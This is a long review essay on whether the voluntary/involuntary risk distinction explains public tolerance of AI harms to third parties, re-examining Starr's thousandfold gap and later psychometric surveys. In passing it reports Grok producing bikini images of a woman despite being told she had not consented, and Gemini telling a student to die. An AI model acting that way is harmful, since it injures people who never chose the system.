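# Voluntary and Involuntary Risk: Does the Distinction Explain What the Public Tolerates When AI Harms Third Parties?

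## The question and the people who never chose the system

An AI image generator exposes its users to risk, along with other people whose photographs they put into it. Users chose the tool, get the picture and can stop at any time, but the people in the photographs may not know the tool exists. Researchers who study how people judge danger call the users' risk voluntary and the photographed people's risk involuntary. Since the late 1960s, they have argued over how far that difference explains why the public tolerates some hazards and opposes others.

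On New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day, as Reuters reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), she saw notifications that other users were asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed the bot would not comply. Yukari had chosen to post the photo, but only the users making the requests had chosen to use Grok on it.

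A voluntary risk is one a person takes on by choosing an activity they could have avoided without undue hardship. An involuntary risk is one that circumstances or other people's choices impose on someone who has no practical way to refuse it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred from accident statistics that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary risks of equal benefit. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) worried that readers were treating Starr's numbers as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

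Many AI systems can harm people who did not choose them. For example, an employer buys screening software, and it gives an applicant the wrong score. If Starr was right, the public should tolerate very little harm of this kind. We need evidence to establish whether that is true, and whether the lack of choice is the reason.

### How much choice makes a risk voluntary

Choice comes in degrees, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a "tolerable cost" or a "practical way to refuse". Whether somebody chose a risk depends on what they knew about it, what else they could have done, and what they would have given up by doing that instead. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the general public by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses stepping off a pavement in traffic as an everyday example of taking a risk for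 a benefit. That description fits someone strolling to a café much better than someone who has to cross the same road to reach the only job in town, although the traffic and the odds are the same for both.

People cannot choose a risk they have never heard of. This is the position of "the unknowing subject of a deepfake image", as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) put it in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI so that it seems authentic. But telling people about a risk does little to give them a choice if they have no alternative. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, examines the protections for people claiming public benefits in North Carolina. The agency must give notice that it uses AI. Claimants cannot enforce that duty, though they still have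 the ordinary benefits appeal. Claimants who do receive the notice still have to deal with the system because they need the money.

Alternatives can also disappear gradually, without coercion. If one employer in fifty scores applicants with software, an applicant who dislikes it can apply to the other forty-nine. Once all fifty use it, the applicant is still formally free to apply elsewhere but can no longer avoid the software. There is no clear point between these cases at which the risk becomes involuntary, so a study that sorts hazards into voluntary and involuntary has to make a judgment about each one.

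Some people who use a system also did not choose it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on children and AI, points out that teachers and parents may have to explain or correct failures in systems they did not select. A teacher who must use the school's grading software every week, for example, may have had no say in buying it. Whether a risk is voluntary therefore depends on the person's situation, not the technology itself. The same driverless taxi poses a voluntary risk to its passenger and an involuntary risk to a pedestrian in front of it.

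### Bystanders, depicted people and decision subjects

Users and deployers both choose to involve an AI system. A user is the person who operates it, and a deployer is the organisation that decides to use it on others. European law makes a similar distinction. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the EU's AI Act. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore a user but not a deployer. A third party is anyone who bears a risk from an AI system that they did not choose to use or deploy.

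Several existing classifications come close to separating people who chose a system from people who did not, but none matches that distinction exactly. *Appendix A*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists "affected individuals", who do not necessarily interact with the system. Li and colleagues call stakeholders "interacting" if they deal with the system directly and intentionally, and "non-interacting" if they do not. A job applicant who answers an AI interviewer's questions is interacting with it, but may have had no other route to the job. Allmendinger and colleagues distinguish the "AI actor", an organisation that provides or deploys the system, from the "AI subject", whoever its use affects. Their AI subjects include a student who was in conversation with Google's Gemini chatbot when it told the student to die.

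*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) comes closest to sorting harmed people by whether they chose the system. It separates users from "participants", who must engage with AI as part of some other process, such as applying for a job, and from the "public", whom AI harms during ordinary civic life that nobody can opt out of. These three groups cover most of the cases relevant to public tolerance.

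| | Bystander | Depicted person | Decision subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A pedestrian near a driverless car | A woman whose photo someone turns into a sexual deepfake | An applicant whom software scores |
| Who chooses the system | The operating company and its passengers, with official permission | The user, and the company that offers the tool | The deployer: an employer, bank, school or public agency |
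| Who benefits | Passengers and the company; bystanders too, if the cars crash less than human drivers | The user and the company | The deployer; some applicants, if decisions become quicker or fairer |
| Who bears the harm | The bystander, and often the passenger in the same crash | The depicted person | The person whom the system wrongly rejects or flags, and their dependants |
| Can the third party refuse? | Only by keeping off the streets | Not beforehand; afterwards they can ask for removal | On paper, by giving up the job, loan or benefit |

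The bystander's position is the oldest of these and the closest to the hazards Starr had in mind. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a dam, which puts the people living near it at risk while people further away share the benefits. Unlike the dam's distant beneficiaries, a passenger who chooses to ride in a driverless car can die in the same collision as a bystander, which may affect how people judge the car.

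In what Li and colleagues call malicious use, the user's apparent benefit is the injury to somebody else, so the depicted person shares no gain that could be set against the risk. Refusing permission does not protect the depicted person either. When Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs, one asked it to put a friend's sister in a bikini and added that she had not given permission, and Grok produced the picture. Yukari could have avoided the risk only by keeping her photographs off the internet, and even then an acquaintance could have photographed her.

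Decision subjects are the hardest to classify because they usually chose to apply for the job or loan, but not how they would be judged. In a hiring example, *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, classes the company that decides to adopt the system as an active stakeholder. It classes applicants' families as passive stakeholders, whom the outcome affects economically or emotionally although they never applied. Children cannot even formally withdraw. The review of AI safety for youth describes systems that grade pupils, measure their engagement or assess child-protection risk, where the child may never use the system or have any meaningful way to challenge its decision.

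One person can hold more than one of these positions. A decision subject, for example, may also be a willing user of the same company's products. In each position, a particular party would have had to act differently to prevent the harm, and that party is never the victim. Li and colleagues see this as a breakdown of a familiar mechanism of accountability, in which people who choose a technology's benefits also take on its risks.

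### Perceived risk, acceptability and tolerance

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between how dangerous people think something is, whether they approve of it, and whether they put up with it. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) separate perceived risk, risk acceptability and risk taking, and there is good reason to make similar distinctions for AI harms. Perceived risk is a belief about danger. Acceptability is a judgment about whether the danger, at its present level, is all right given what comes with it. Tolerance means putting up with a risk in practice, with or without approving of it or knowing about it.

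An applicant may believe that scoring software often makes mistakes and consider its use unacceptable, but still submit the application. A parent may think it very unlikely that anyone will make a sexual deepfake of their child, but still want the apps banned. A pedestrian may tolerate a driverless car at a crossing without perceiving any risk from it or judging whether it is acceptable, because they have not noticed that it has no driver.

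The Health and Safety Executive uses "tolerable" more narrowly. In its guide, to tolerate a risk is to live with it for certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to want it reduced further where possible. To accept a risk is to be prepared "to take it pretty well as it is". This sense of "tolerable" suits a nuclear power station, which everyone nearby knows about. It fits AI less well because it assumes that people know about the risk and trust whoever controls it, and a third party may do neither.

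Tolerance in the wider sense is hard to interpret. Otway and Cohen objected that accident records show the actual levels of risk but cannot show how people perceived the risks and benefits at the time. This objection is strongest for involuntary risks. An observer can at least infer a preference from a climber's decision to keep climbing. Someone who keeps living below a dam, or keeps applying for jobs, may approve of the risk, be unaware of it, or be unable to avoid it.

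Evidence about imposed risks therefore has to come largely from how people push back when they can, through complaints, lawsuits, votes and protests, and from the limits that officials set under public pressure. In the Health and Safety Executive's account, once society regulates a risk, the individuals who bear it no longer make the relevant judgments, and the decision to run major risks belongs to public discussion, representative institutions and the courts. A government can permit a system that the people most exposed to it would have refused. When that happens, the country tolerates the system even though those people do not.

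Surveys raise a similar problem, because their results depend on who answers. Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that nobody should judge a technology's risk apart from its benefits, or decide whether that risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. A national poll on driverless cars mixes people who hope to ride in one with people who will only encounter one as pedestrians, so its average describes neither group.

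### The direction, size and cause claims

Otway and Cohen reproduce Starr's conclusion that the public will accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. People who cite it usually take it to mean that the lack of choice explains the difference. That interpretation combines three claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The direction claim is that people tolerate imposed risks less than chosen ones. The Health and Safety Executive asserts this, writing that people demand very low levels for the extra risks that others' activities add, compared with the risks they accept for themselves. A finding would support the claim if it showed that people object more, or permit less, when the victim had no choice, for harms of similar severity and likelihood and activities of similar benefit. A finding that people treat the two alike, or are harsher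 on chosen risks, would count against it. A poll in which nine people in ten condemn sexual deepfakes can't test the claim unless it is compared with views of a similar harm that the victim risked willingly.

The size claim is that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. On the Health and Safety Executive's rough scale of fatal risks, the yearly chance of being killed at work is about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home is about 1 in a million. If the size claim is right, people who would accept the miner's level of risk in an activity they chose would tolerate only the gas explosion's level if someone else imposed it. Independent methods that converged on a ratio near 1,000 would support the claim. A steady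 ratio of two or ten would refute it but still be consistent with the direction claim, and a ratio that varied widely with the analyst's assumptions would suggest that no single number exists.

Researchers can test the thousandfold figure for only some AI harms. They can divide the rate of road deaths by the death rate from a chosen risk. But a humiliating fake image or a wrongly refused benefit has no obvious common unit with a chosen risk, and ratings of concern don't provide one, since a score of six on a seven-point scale does not mean twice the risk of a score of three. So for people depicted in fake images or subject to AI decisions, the figure is close to untestable unless researchers find a substitute measure, such as what people would pay to avoid the harm.

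The cause claim is that the lack of choice itself produces the gap. This claim matters most for AI policy, but statistics on existing hazards are worst at testing it, because imposed risks tend to differ from chosen ones in other ways. They may be newer or more frightening, or their benefits may go to somebody else. Otway and Cohen argued that many factors shape attitudes to risk at once, and that researchers may not know all of them, let alone have recorded them. The best support would be a change in tolerance in experiments that vary only whether the person could have refused and keep the harm, its probability and the benefit fixed. The claim would be weaker if the gap closed once researchers accounted for dread, control or the unfair division of benefits.

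Comparing involuntary AI harms with one another also tests the distinction. The pedestrian, the woman in the deepfake and the rejected applicant all lacked a practical way to refuse. If the public reacts very differently to their injuries when the harms are about equally grave, something other than the lack of choice must explain the difference. One obvious candidate is the user's intention to do harm, since the person who makes a sexual deepfake does so deliberately, while the company running a driverless car does not mean to hit anyone.

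## How Starr derived the thousandfold gap from accident statistics

The thousandfold gap is the distance between two lines on a graph. Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published his analysis in *Science* in 1969 and repeated it with little change in 1971 and 1974. The size of the gap depends on where he drew the lines, and he had few data points to base them on.

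### From accident records to two lines

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr wanted to measure how much benefit people require from a technology in return for the accidental deaths it causes. The public had never voted on this trade-off, but Starr assumed that society had found acceptable balances through trial and error. If so, the death rate from a long-established technology should roughly indicate how much risk the public will accept in return for its benefits. Economists call a preference inferred from what people do, rather than what they say, a revealed preference.

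Otway and Cohen quote the two assumptions that Starr stated openly, that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns of death in the public use of technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions. The premise about trial and error requires a third assumption, that the process of correction is more or less complete. An analyst who took the death rate of early motoring as the public's settled preference would have been wrong, because the rate was still partway through a long decline.

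Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure. For example, if one person in a hundred dies of disease in a year, which has 8,760 hours, the risk of dying from disease is a little over one in a million per hour. A sport that kills one participant for every million hours of play is then about as dangerous per hour as disease.

Benefit was harder to measure because it had to be expressed in money per person per year. For activities that people choose, Starr used what they spend to approximate what they gain. For imposed activities, he used the activity's contribution to income, which involved a lot of estimating. For electricity, he started from the correlation between energy use and national income, took the share of energy used to generate electricity, and estimated how much income per person the United States would lose without electricity. The result was about $1,000 a year,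 or almost a quarter of the country's output per person.

He then sorted the activities into voluntary and involuntary and plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales, where equal steps multiply a quantity by the same amount. A straight line on such a graph means that risk rises as a power of benefit, and the slope gives the power. The vertical distance between parallel lines represents a fixed ratio of risks. Starr's voluntary line ran about three factors of ten above his involuntary one, a roughly thousandfold difference in risk at the same level of benefit.

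The thousandfold figure compares the risks the public accepts from chosen and imposed activities that provide equal benefit. If a hobby is worth $500 a year to each participant and kills one of them per million hours, Starr's lines imply that the public would tolerate an imposed activity with the same benefit per person only if it killed no more than one person per billion hours. The figure does not mean that chosen activities kill a thousand times more people than imposed ones, or that they are a thousand times more dangerous on average.

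### Risk and the cube of the benefit

Starr drew two more findings from the same material. The first was that accepted risk seemed to rise roughly with the third power of benefit, so that people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He noticed this pattern when he plotted miners' accident rates against their hourly wages, which ran from about $2 to $4.50. He then saw the same slope in the graph of voluntary and involuntary activities.

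Starr also found that people seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. His main evidence was driving. Over the first six decades of the twentieth century, the risk of driving fell as the share of Americans who travelled by car grew, until almost everyone did so and the risk levelled off just below that of disease. Because so many people took part, Starr thought this level was probably "a true societal judgement" on how much risk the benefit was worth. He made the same comparison for the Vietnam War. Assuming that the public expected some long-range benefit from the war, he found that its risk, averaged over all of society, was not very different from the average risk of disease.

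If the yardstick were sound, it would be more useful to a regulator than the thousandfold gap, because it would give a starting level of risk. The gap shows only how much lower an imposed risk should be than a chosen one.

Starr hedged all of this, and Otway and Cohen credit him with making the proper reservations. He offered the relationships as "interesting points", wrote that the cube rule held "crudely", and allowed that the benefits might be "real or imagined". He also warned that authorities or dogma can disturb the public's acceptance of involuntary risks. If people live quietly beside a plant because officials have assured them it is safe, the accident record partly reflects their trust in officials and not only their preferences about risk.

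### Otway and Cohen refit the lines

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen were struck by how neat Starr's results were for such an untidy method. In a 1975 memorandum from a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and an institute for systems analysis in Austria, they kept his data and his way of calculating, but used a computer to find the best-fitting curves. Starr commented on a draft and gave them the list of hazards he had used to draw his line for involuntary risks.

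Otway and Cohen began with the miners. A miner's wage pays mostly for labour, and only the part that compensates for danger belongs on the benefit axis. They therefore subtracted the going rate for the basic work, which they put at about $2.00 an hour in 1967. The accident rate rose almost linearly with the remainder.

The same accidents can suggest either a cubic or a linear relationship between risk and pay, depending on how much of the wage is counted. Suppose one miner earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $4.50. The second miner's total wage is 1.8 times higher, and the cube of 1.8 is about 5.8. The part above $2.00 is five times higher, at $2.50 instead of 50 cents. So if the second miner's job is five or six times as dangerous, risk appears to rise with the cube of the total wage but in direct proportion to the part above $2.00. Even that part probably overstates the pay for danger,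 since the wage-setting handbooks that Otway and Cohen consulted attribute at most a tenth of total pay to job hazards.

Other facts about mining fit neither version. Larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones but had fewer accidents. If wages compensated for risk, the mines with more accidents would have paid more. Otway and Cohen also cite Connolly and Mazur, who added other kinds of mining and other states to Starr's data and concluded that the figures did not justify a third-power relationship, "or any relationship".

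For the activities Starr had classed as voluntary, the best fit was risk rising with the 1.8 power of benefit. On that fit, doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by about 3.5, compared with eight under Starr's third-power relationship.

The data behind the involuntary line were weaker. Its four points were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Nobody benefits from floods or lightning, and Starr assigned them no benefit in his appendices, so the position of natural hazards along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen dropped that point and fitted a curve to the other three. In their fit, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 64.

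Two of those three points also fit poorly in an involuntary group, since drivers and airline passengers choose to travel, at least in the sense that they buy the car or the ticket. There is a case for Starr's classification, because by the 1960s many Americans had no other practical way to get to work, and passengers have no say in how an airline maintains its planes. But the motor vehicle figure includes the deaths of both pedestrians and drivers, and a single point cannot represent both. If Starr had classed cars and aircraft as voluntary, electricity would have been the only involuntary activity with a measured benefit, and he could not have fitted a slope to that one point.

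Once the two lines have different slopes, they cross, and the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk depends on the level of benefit. The table illustrates this with the refitted exponents, 1.8 and 6. It assumes a starting ratio of a thousand and measures risk in units of the involuntary risk that people accept at the starting benefit.

| Benefit, compared with the start | Accepted voluntary risk | Accepted involuntary risk | Ratio of voluntary to involuntary |
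|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 times | about 3,500 | 64 | about 54 |
| 3 times | about 7,200 | 729 | about 10 |
| 5.2 times | about 19,400 | about 19,800 | about 1 |
| 10 times | about 63,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1/16 |

Each doubling of the benefit shrinks the gap about 18-fold, because the exponents differ by 4.2 and 2^4.2 is about 18. The gap disappears at a little over five times the starting benefit. At ten times, the public would supposedly accept sixteen times more risk from imposed activities than from chosen ones. Hardly anybody believes that, which is a good reason to distrust both the refitted curves and the original ones.

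Otway and Cohen distrusted the fitted curves too. They fitted them only to test Starr's cube rule impartially, and they wrote that the data did not really justify curve-fitting, because with so few points, changing one can greatly change the fitted line.

For electricity, Starr had reasoned from national income to a benefit of about $1,000 a person. Otway and Cohen instead looked up what the electricity, gas and sanitation industries together contributed to the economy, which was $25 billion. Even if electricity accounted for all of that, the benefit would be only about $100 for each American. They did not claim that the lower number was right. Starr's method counts everything that an economy could not do without power, theirs counts roughly what the industry itself adds, and an analyst could defend either.

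Under Starr's own cube rule, a tenfold disagreement about benefit is enough to undo a thousandfold gap. In another illustrative calculation, the death rate from electricity stays the same and a line with a cubic slope passes through the point. If the benefit is $100 instead of $1,000, the line is a thousand times higher at every level of benefit. For electricity alone, the choice between two reasonable accounting methods shifts the line by as much as the entire difference between voluntary and involuntary risk. The other points on the line would reduce the effect, but only two of them had any benefit attached.

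The evidence for the disease yardstick was also weak. While the share of people travelling by car rose about sevenfold, disposable income after inflation rose about fourfold, so people may have bought cars because they could now afford them, regardless of the death rate. Otway and Cohen raised this possibility to show that Starr's curves were consistent with more than one explanation, and they noted that he had never claimed to have shown cause and effect.

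Otway and Cohen still accepted, but only as an opinion, Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk when it is voluntary. They thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure seemed to play an important part in whether people accept a risk. But they called any particular ratio drawn from Starr's data speculative. That judgment of the ratio seems right to me and, if anything, too lenient.

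### What a record of deaths can reveal about preferences

Revealed preference has one clear advantage over asking people what they think. It uses decisions that people and governments have actually made, with real consequences, and so avoids what Otway and Cohen call the artificialities of the laboratory. If someone tells an interviewer that driving is far too dangerous and then drives home, Starr's method uses the decision to drive. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave up that advantage when they replied to Starr in 1978 with a survey, but they gained direct access to opinions.

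Accident records don't show how dangerous people thought an activity was, so it is hard to tell which preference a decision reveals. Otway and Cohen add that people are poor intuitive statisticians and that past decisions rested on imperfect information, so the same public might decide differently with better or worse information. Misjudging risks could produce a gap by itself. If people judged chosen risks correctly but believed imposed ones were ten times worse than they are, they would reject imposed risks at a tenth of the actual level at which they reject chosen ones, even if they had no objection to being unable to refuse.

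Starr's method also requires preferences to last, but technology quickly changes the society that holds them. Physical danger may matter less to people's decisions than Starr's graph implies. People take up risky activities for prestige, for instance, and may hardly think about the chance of dying.

Some of the earliest public criticism was about who can buy safety. In The Washington Post's *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970), the biologist Joshua Lederberg objected to how Starr had applied his method to nuclear power. Starr had counted about four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of conventional generating capacity and used that rate as the standard for a nuclear plant. If a nuclear catastrophe caused ten fatal cancers, a plant would need to run for only two and a half years between catastrophes to meet it. On this reckoning, the owners' wish to protect their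 investment set a stricter limit than the public's tolerance, since they would need to keep the plant running for at least thirty years.

Lederberg thought these were the wrong questions. He did not know whether the fallout would cause five cancers or five hundred. At four deaths a year, five would equal fifteen months of operation and five hundred would equal 125 years. The calculation also left out injuries to the fetus and genetic mutations. His best point was that he could bring his family's risk from electricity at home below the average by paying extra for safe wiring, looking after his appliances and teaching his family to be careful. He could not buy similar protection from a reactor accident, and he was "not sure where I could emigrate" to escape the risk.

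Electricity was one of the points on the involuntary line, so who was included in its death count matters for the thousandfold gap. According to The Washington Post column, Starr counted every fatality connected in any way with conventional power. Some of the people who died could have reduced their own risk cheaply, and others could not have reduced it at all. Sorting whole industries into voluntary and involuntary hides this difference, which is what Starr's graph is supposed to measure.

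The figures for voluntary risks have a similar problem. The unsigned *Note on Starr's analysis*, in Lederberg's papers, lists "thrill values" among the difficulties. A mountaineer may enjoy a climb partly because it is dangerous. If so, the death rate among mountaineers reflects some appetite for danger as well as tolerance of it, and comparing them with people who live near a power station will exaggerate the effect of choice alone. Another difficulty in the note is how to define the boundaries of an activity whose risks vary widely, as they do with cars and guns. An average for driving, for example, combines sober daytime commuters with drunk drivers at night.

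Fischhoff later returned to this approach in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* uses the term bootstrapping for methods that search the historical record for precedents to guide new decisions, and compares them with expert judgment and formal analysis. It concludes that no single all-purpose number can express acceptable risk for a society, because accepting a risk is always a choice between alternatives. A town that tolerates a polluting power station when the alternative is no electricity has not agreed to the same pollution when a cleaner station is available. Starr's graph includes benefits but not the alternatives that people rejected or lacked.

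Fischhoff and colleagues also deny that any method of this kind is free of values. They argue that each favours particular interests, so choosing a method is itself a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter". Suppose an analyst relying on historical precedent studies a chemical plant that has operated for forty years beside a neighbourhood whose residents complained and lost. The accident record would look the same if the residents had been content. An analyst who assumes that people accept whatever risks persist will wrongly conclude that these residents consented, and will then recommend a similar risk for the next neighbourhood.

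The death rate from an imposed activity, then, may reflect only the risk that people living nearby failed to prevent. If so, the true tolerance for imposed risk could be lower than Starr estimated, and the gap wider than a thousandfold. Misplaced fear or a better measure of benefit could instead make the gap much narrower. We can't tell from the accident records whether the true gap is wider or narrower than Starr's estimate.

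Fischhoff and colleagues recommended using the method alongside other approaches and repeating analyses as criticism came in. This is reasonable advice, since the method's main fault is that people took its first results too seriously.

Later analysts tried to break the gap into parts. One attempt is Litai's (1980) doctoral thesis in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A risk comparison methodology for the assessment of acceptable risk*. It relies mainly on the risk conversion factor, a number by which an analyst multiplies one kind of risk before comparing it with another. Suppose, for illustration, that people accept a thousand times less risk from a set of imposed hazards than from a set of chosen ones, and that the imposed hazards are also newer. If newness alone makes people ten times stricter, lack of choice can explain only the remaining hundredfold difference.

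This method is a better test than Starr's two lines on a graph of whether voluntariness causes people to tolerate more risk, because it allows for other causes. But multiplying the factors together makes sense only if each works independently of the others, and the hazards that people cannot refuse are often also new and beyond their control. An analyst with only a few dozen hazards is unlikely to be able to separate these effects. If the figures for risk and benefit come from accident records, they also have the same problems as Starr's.

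### The inputs a comparison needs

Repeating Starr's analysis for a new technology requires a common unit of harm, a count of the people exposed, a measure of benefit and a level of risk that has stabilized. Starr had a good unit of harm but weaker versions of the other three.

Starr measured risk in deaths. Deaths are easy to count and can reasonably be compared with one another, which is why the method suits transport so well. But it leaves out every harm short of death. An analyst who wants to include injuries must decide how many broken legs equal a fatality, and that choice will change the result. When software rejects job applicants, there are no deaths to count.

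A fatality rate depends on how many people are exposed and for how long. If a sport and a background hazard each kill one in 100,000 of the people exposed to them in a year, their annual risks are equal. But if those people practise the sport for 50 hours a year and are exposed to the hazard for all 8,760, the sport is about 175 times more dangerous per hour. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who switched between them could create or remove much of a gap. Exposure is harder to count for third parties. Deaths per mile measure the danger a driverless car adds to the road, but a pedestrian's risk depends on how many such cars go past and how much time the pedestrian spends on foot. For a tool that makes fake images, the people exposed could be everyone who has ever been photographed.

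Starr plotted the average benefit per person involved, without separating those who gained from those at risk. This works tolerably if they are the same people. But a bystander may gain a little from a technology, and a person depicted in a sexual deepfake gains nothing. A logarithmic axis has no position for zero, which is why Starr's natural hazards sat at an arbitrary place on the involuntary line. The same problem would arise for every harm that brings the victim no benefit. Under the cube rule, the acceptable risk in such cases is zero whether the risk is chosen or imposed, so the ratio between the two is undefined.

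The last requirement is time, because Starr's premise of trial and error needs a technology that people have used, complained about and corrected until its death rate became roughly stable. Cars took more than half a century to reach that point. For a younger technology, an analyst can borrow a level from an older one, as Starr did when he held nuclear plants to the record of conventional power, but that level is only a target and doesn't show what the public thinks of the new technology. Driverless cars add a further difficulty because a company can change the software across its whole fleet in a night, so last year's death rate may describe software that is no longer in use.

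## What rating surveys show about chosen and imposed risks

In 1978, Fischhoff and his colleagues, including the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, answered Starr by asking people for their opinions. Their approach became known as the psychometric method. Researchers ask people to rate a list of hazards on the same set of scales, then look for patterns in the average ratings. Preferences that people state when asked, rather than reveal through their behaviour, are called expressed preferences.

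### Thirty activities and nine scales

The 76 respondents in 1978 were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who repeated the survey 35 years later, quote the original description of the League as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group". The survey listed 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, surgery, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power.

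Some respondents judged only the benefits of each item to society, and others judged only the risk of dying from it. Both groups ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest one a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity twice as risky as the safest one got a 20. Respondents rating the risk of motor vehicles were supposed to count everyone the vehicles might kill, including cyclists and pedestrians.

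Respondents then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. "Acceptable" meant that further safety would not be worth its cost. Those who thought an activity too risky wrote down how many times safer it should be, and those who thought it could be riskier wrote down how many times riskier it could be. The researchers averaged these answers into an adjustment factor and divided the perceived risk by it to get an acceptable-risk score. In the later survey, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and an adjustment factor of 7.9, so their acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3. Pesticides had a perceived risk of 31 and a factor of about 0.7. Respondents thought pesticides could be riskier, so their acceptable risk was higher, at 44.5.

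Finally, respondents rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. One scale ran from voluntary (1) to involuntary (7). The others covered how soon the risk causes death, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, whether skill or care can prevent death, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

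The voluntariness scale can hide third parties' lack of choice, because respondents were supposed to choose a number near the middle if some people took on a risk voluntarily and others did not. A rating of 4 can therefore mean that everyone exposed has some choice, or that half have plenty and half have none.

In the 1978 survey, half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer, and only 10 per cent that it could be riskier. People evidently did not share the assumption behind Starr's method that society had already found the right balance between risks and benefits. Perceived risk had little relation to perceived benefit. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, as Starr would have predicted, but the correlations were modest, at 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Even at the higher correlation, benefit accounted for less than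 a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk.

### A double standard for more than choice

Fischhoff and colleagues redrew Starr's graph using people's ratings of risk and benefit instead of deaths and dollars. For the same benefit, respondents would accept more risk from activities they considered voluntary. But they made the same kind of allowance for risks they considered controllable, familiar or well known. The survey therefore supported the claim that people tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, but these other qualities could also explain why they do.

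*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, contrasts survey results with Starr's conclusion that voluntariness was the key to whether people accept a risk. In the surveys, acceptance also seemed to depend on familiarity, control, knowledge, catastrophic potential (whether a hazard can kill many people at once) and equity (whether the people at risk share the benefits). Slovic kept this longer list in *Perception of risk*, his 1987 review of the field for *Science*.

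*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists voluntariness among seven features that affect people's attitudes to hazards but are missing from summary statistics of deaths. In a conference chapter the same year, however, the three researchers questioned Starr's hypothesis and raised the possibility that voluntariness is irrelevant to how much risk people accept, according to a summary in the blog post *Facts and Fears* (2009).

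On that view, people object to involuntary risks because of other features those risks tend to have. People who live near a reactor may have had no say in building it, but they also can't prevent a meltdown by being careful, and a meltdown could kill many of them at once. If those features account for their opposition, they would object just as strongly to a reactor they had voted for. The rating data could not show whether this suggestion was right.

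Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version online in August 2013 with 75 people from across the United States, of whom 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. The 30 activities ranked in much the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. The double standard is much harder to find in the new figures. Six activities have almost the same perceived benefit, between 58 and 62, so they allow a rough test of Starr's idea. The table lists them from the most voluntary to the least.

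| Activity | Voluntariness (7 = involuntary) | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Adjustment factor | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire fighting | 2.73 | 59 | 56 | 1.4 | 40.4 |
| Police work | 2.84 | 61 | 54 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.04 | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Railways | 3.36 | 61 | 35 | 0.9 | 37.8 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 3.78 | 62 | 20 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |

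The last column rises and falls from top to bottom, whereas it should fall steadily if people tolerated imposed risks less. Nuclear power is by far the least voluntary of the six, yet respondents would accept about four times as much risk from it as from motor vehicles. Fire fighting and police work are both jobs that people choose, with similar benefits and risks, but their acceptable scores differ ninefold. Some respondents may have been thinking of people killed by police, who did not choose the risk, but the survey cannot show whether they were.

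Six activities are too few to refute Starr, and the acceptable-risk scores look unreliable in any case. Two-thirds of all the judgments in 2013 were that the present risk was fine, so the adjustment factors depend heavily on the minority who wanted a change and on how large a number they typed. By these scores, skiing needed to be 12 times safer, while handguns, which had the highest perceived risk on the list, hardly needed to be safer at all. Acceptable risk also no longer rose with perceived benefit. The task was tedious, and respondents spent an average of about 90 minutes on it and were paid $3.

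### Dread risk and unknown risk

Ratings on the nine scales tend to rise and fall together. A hazard that people dread, for instance, usually also strikes them as deadly. Psychologists summarise such overlaps with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated scales with a few combined ones, called factors, that preserve most of the differences between the hazards. Two factors captured 80 per cent of the variation in the ratings in 1978 and 84 per cent in 2013.

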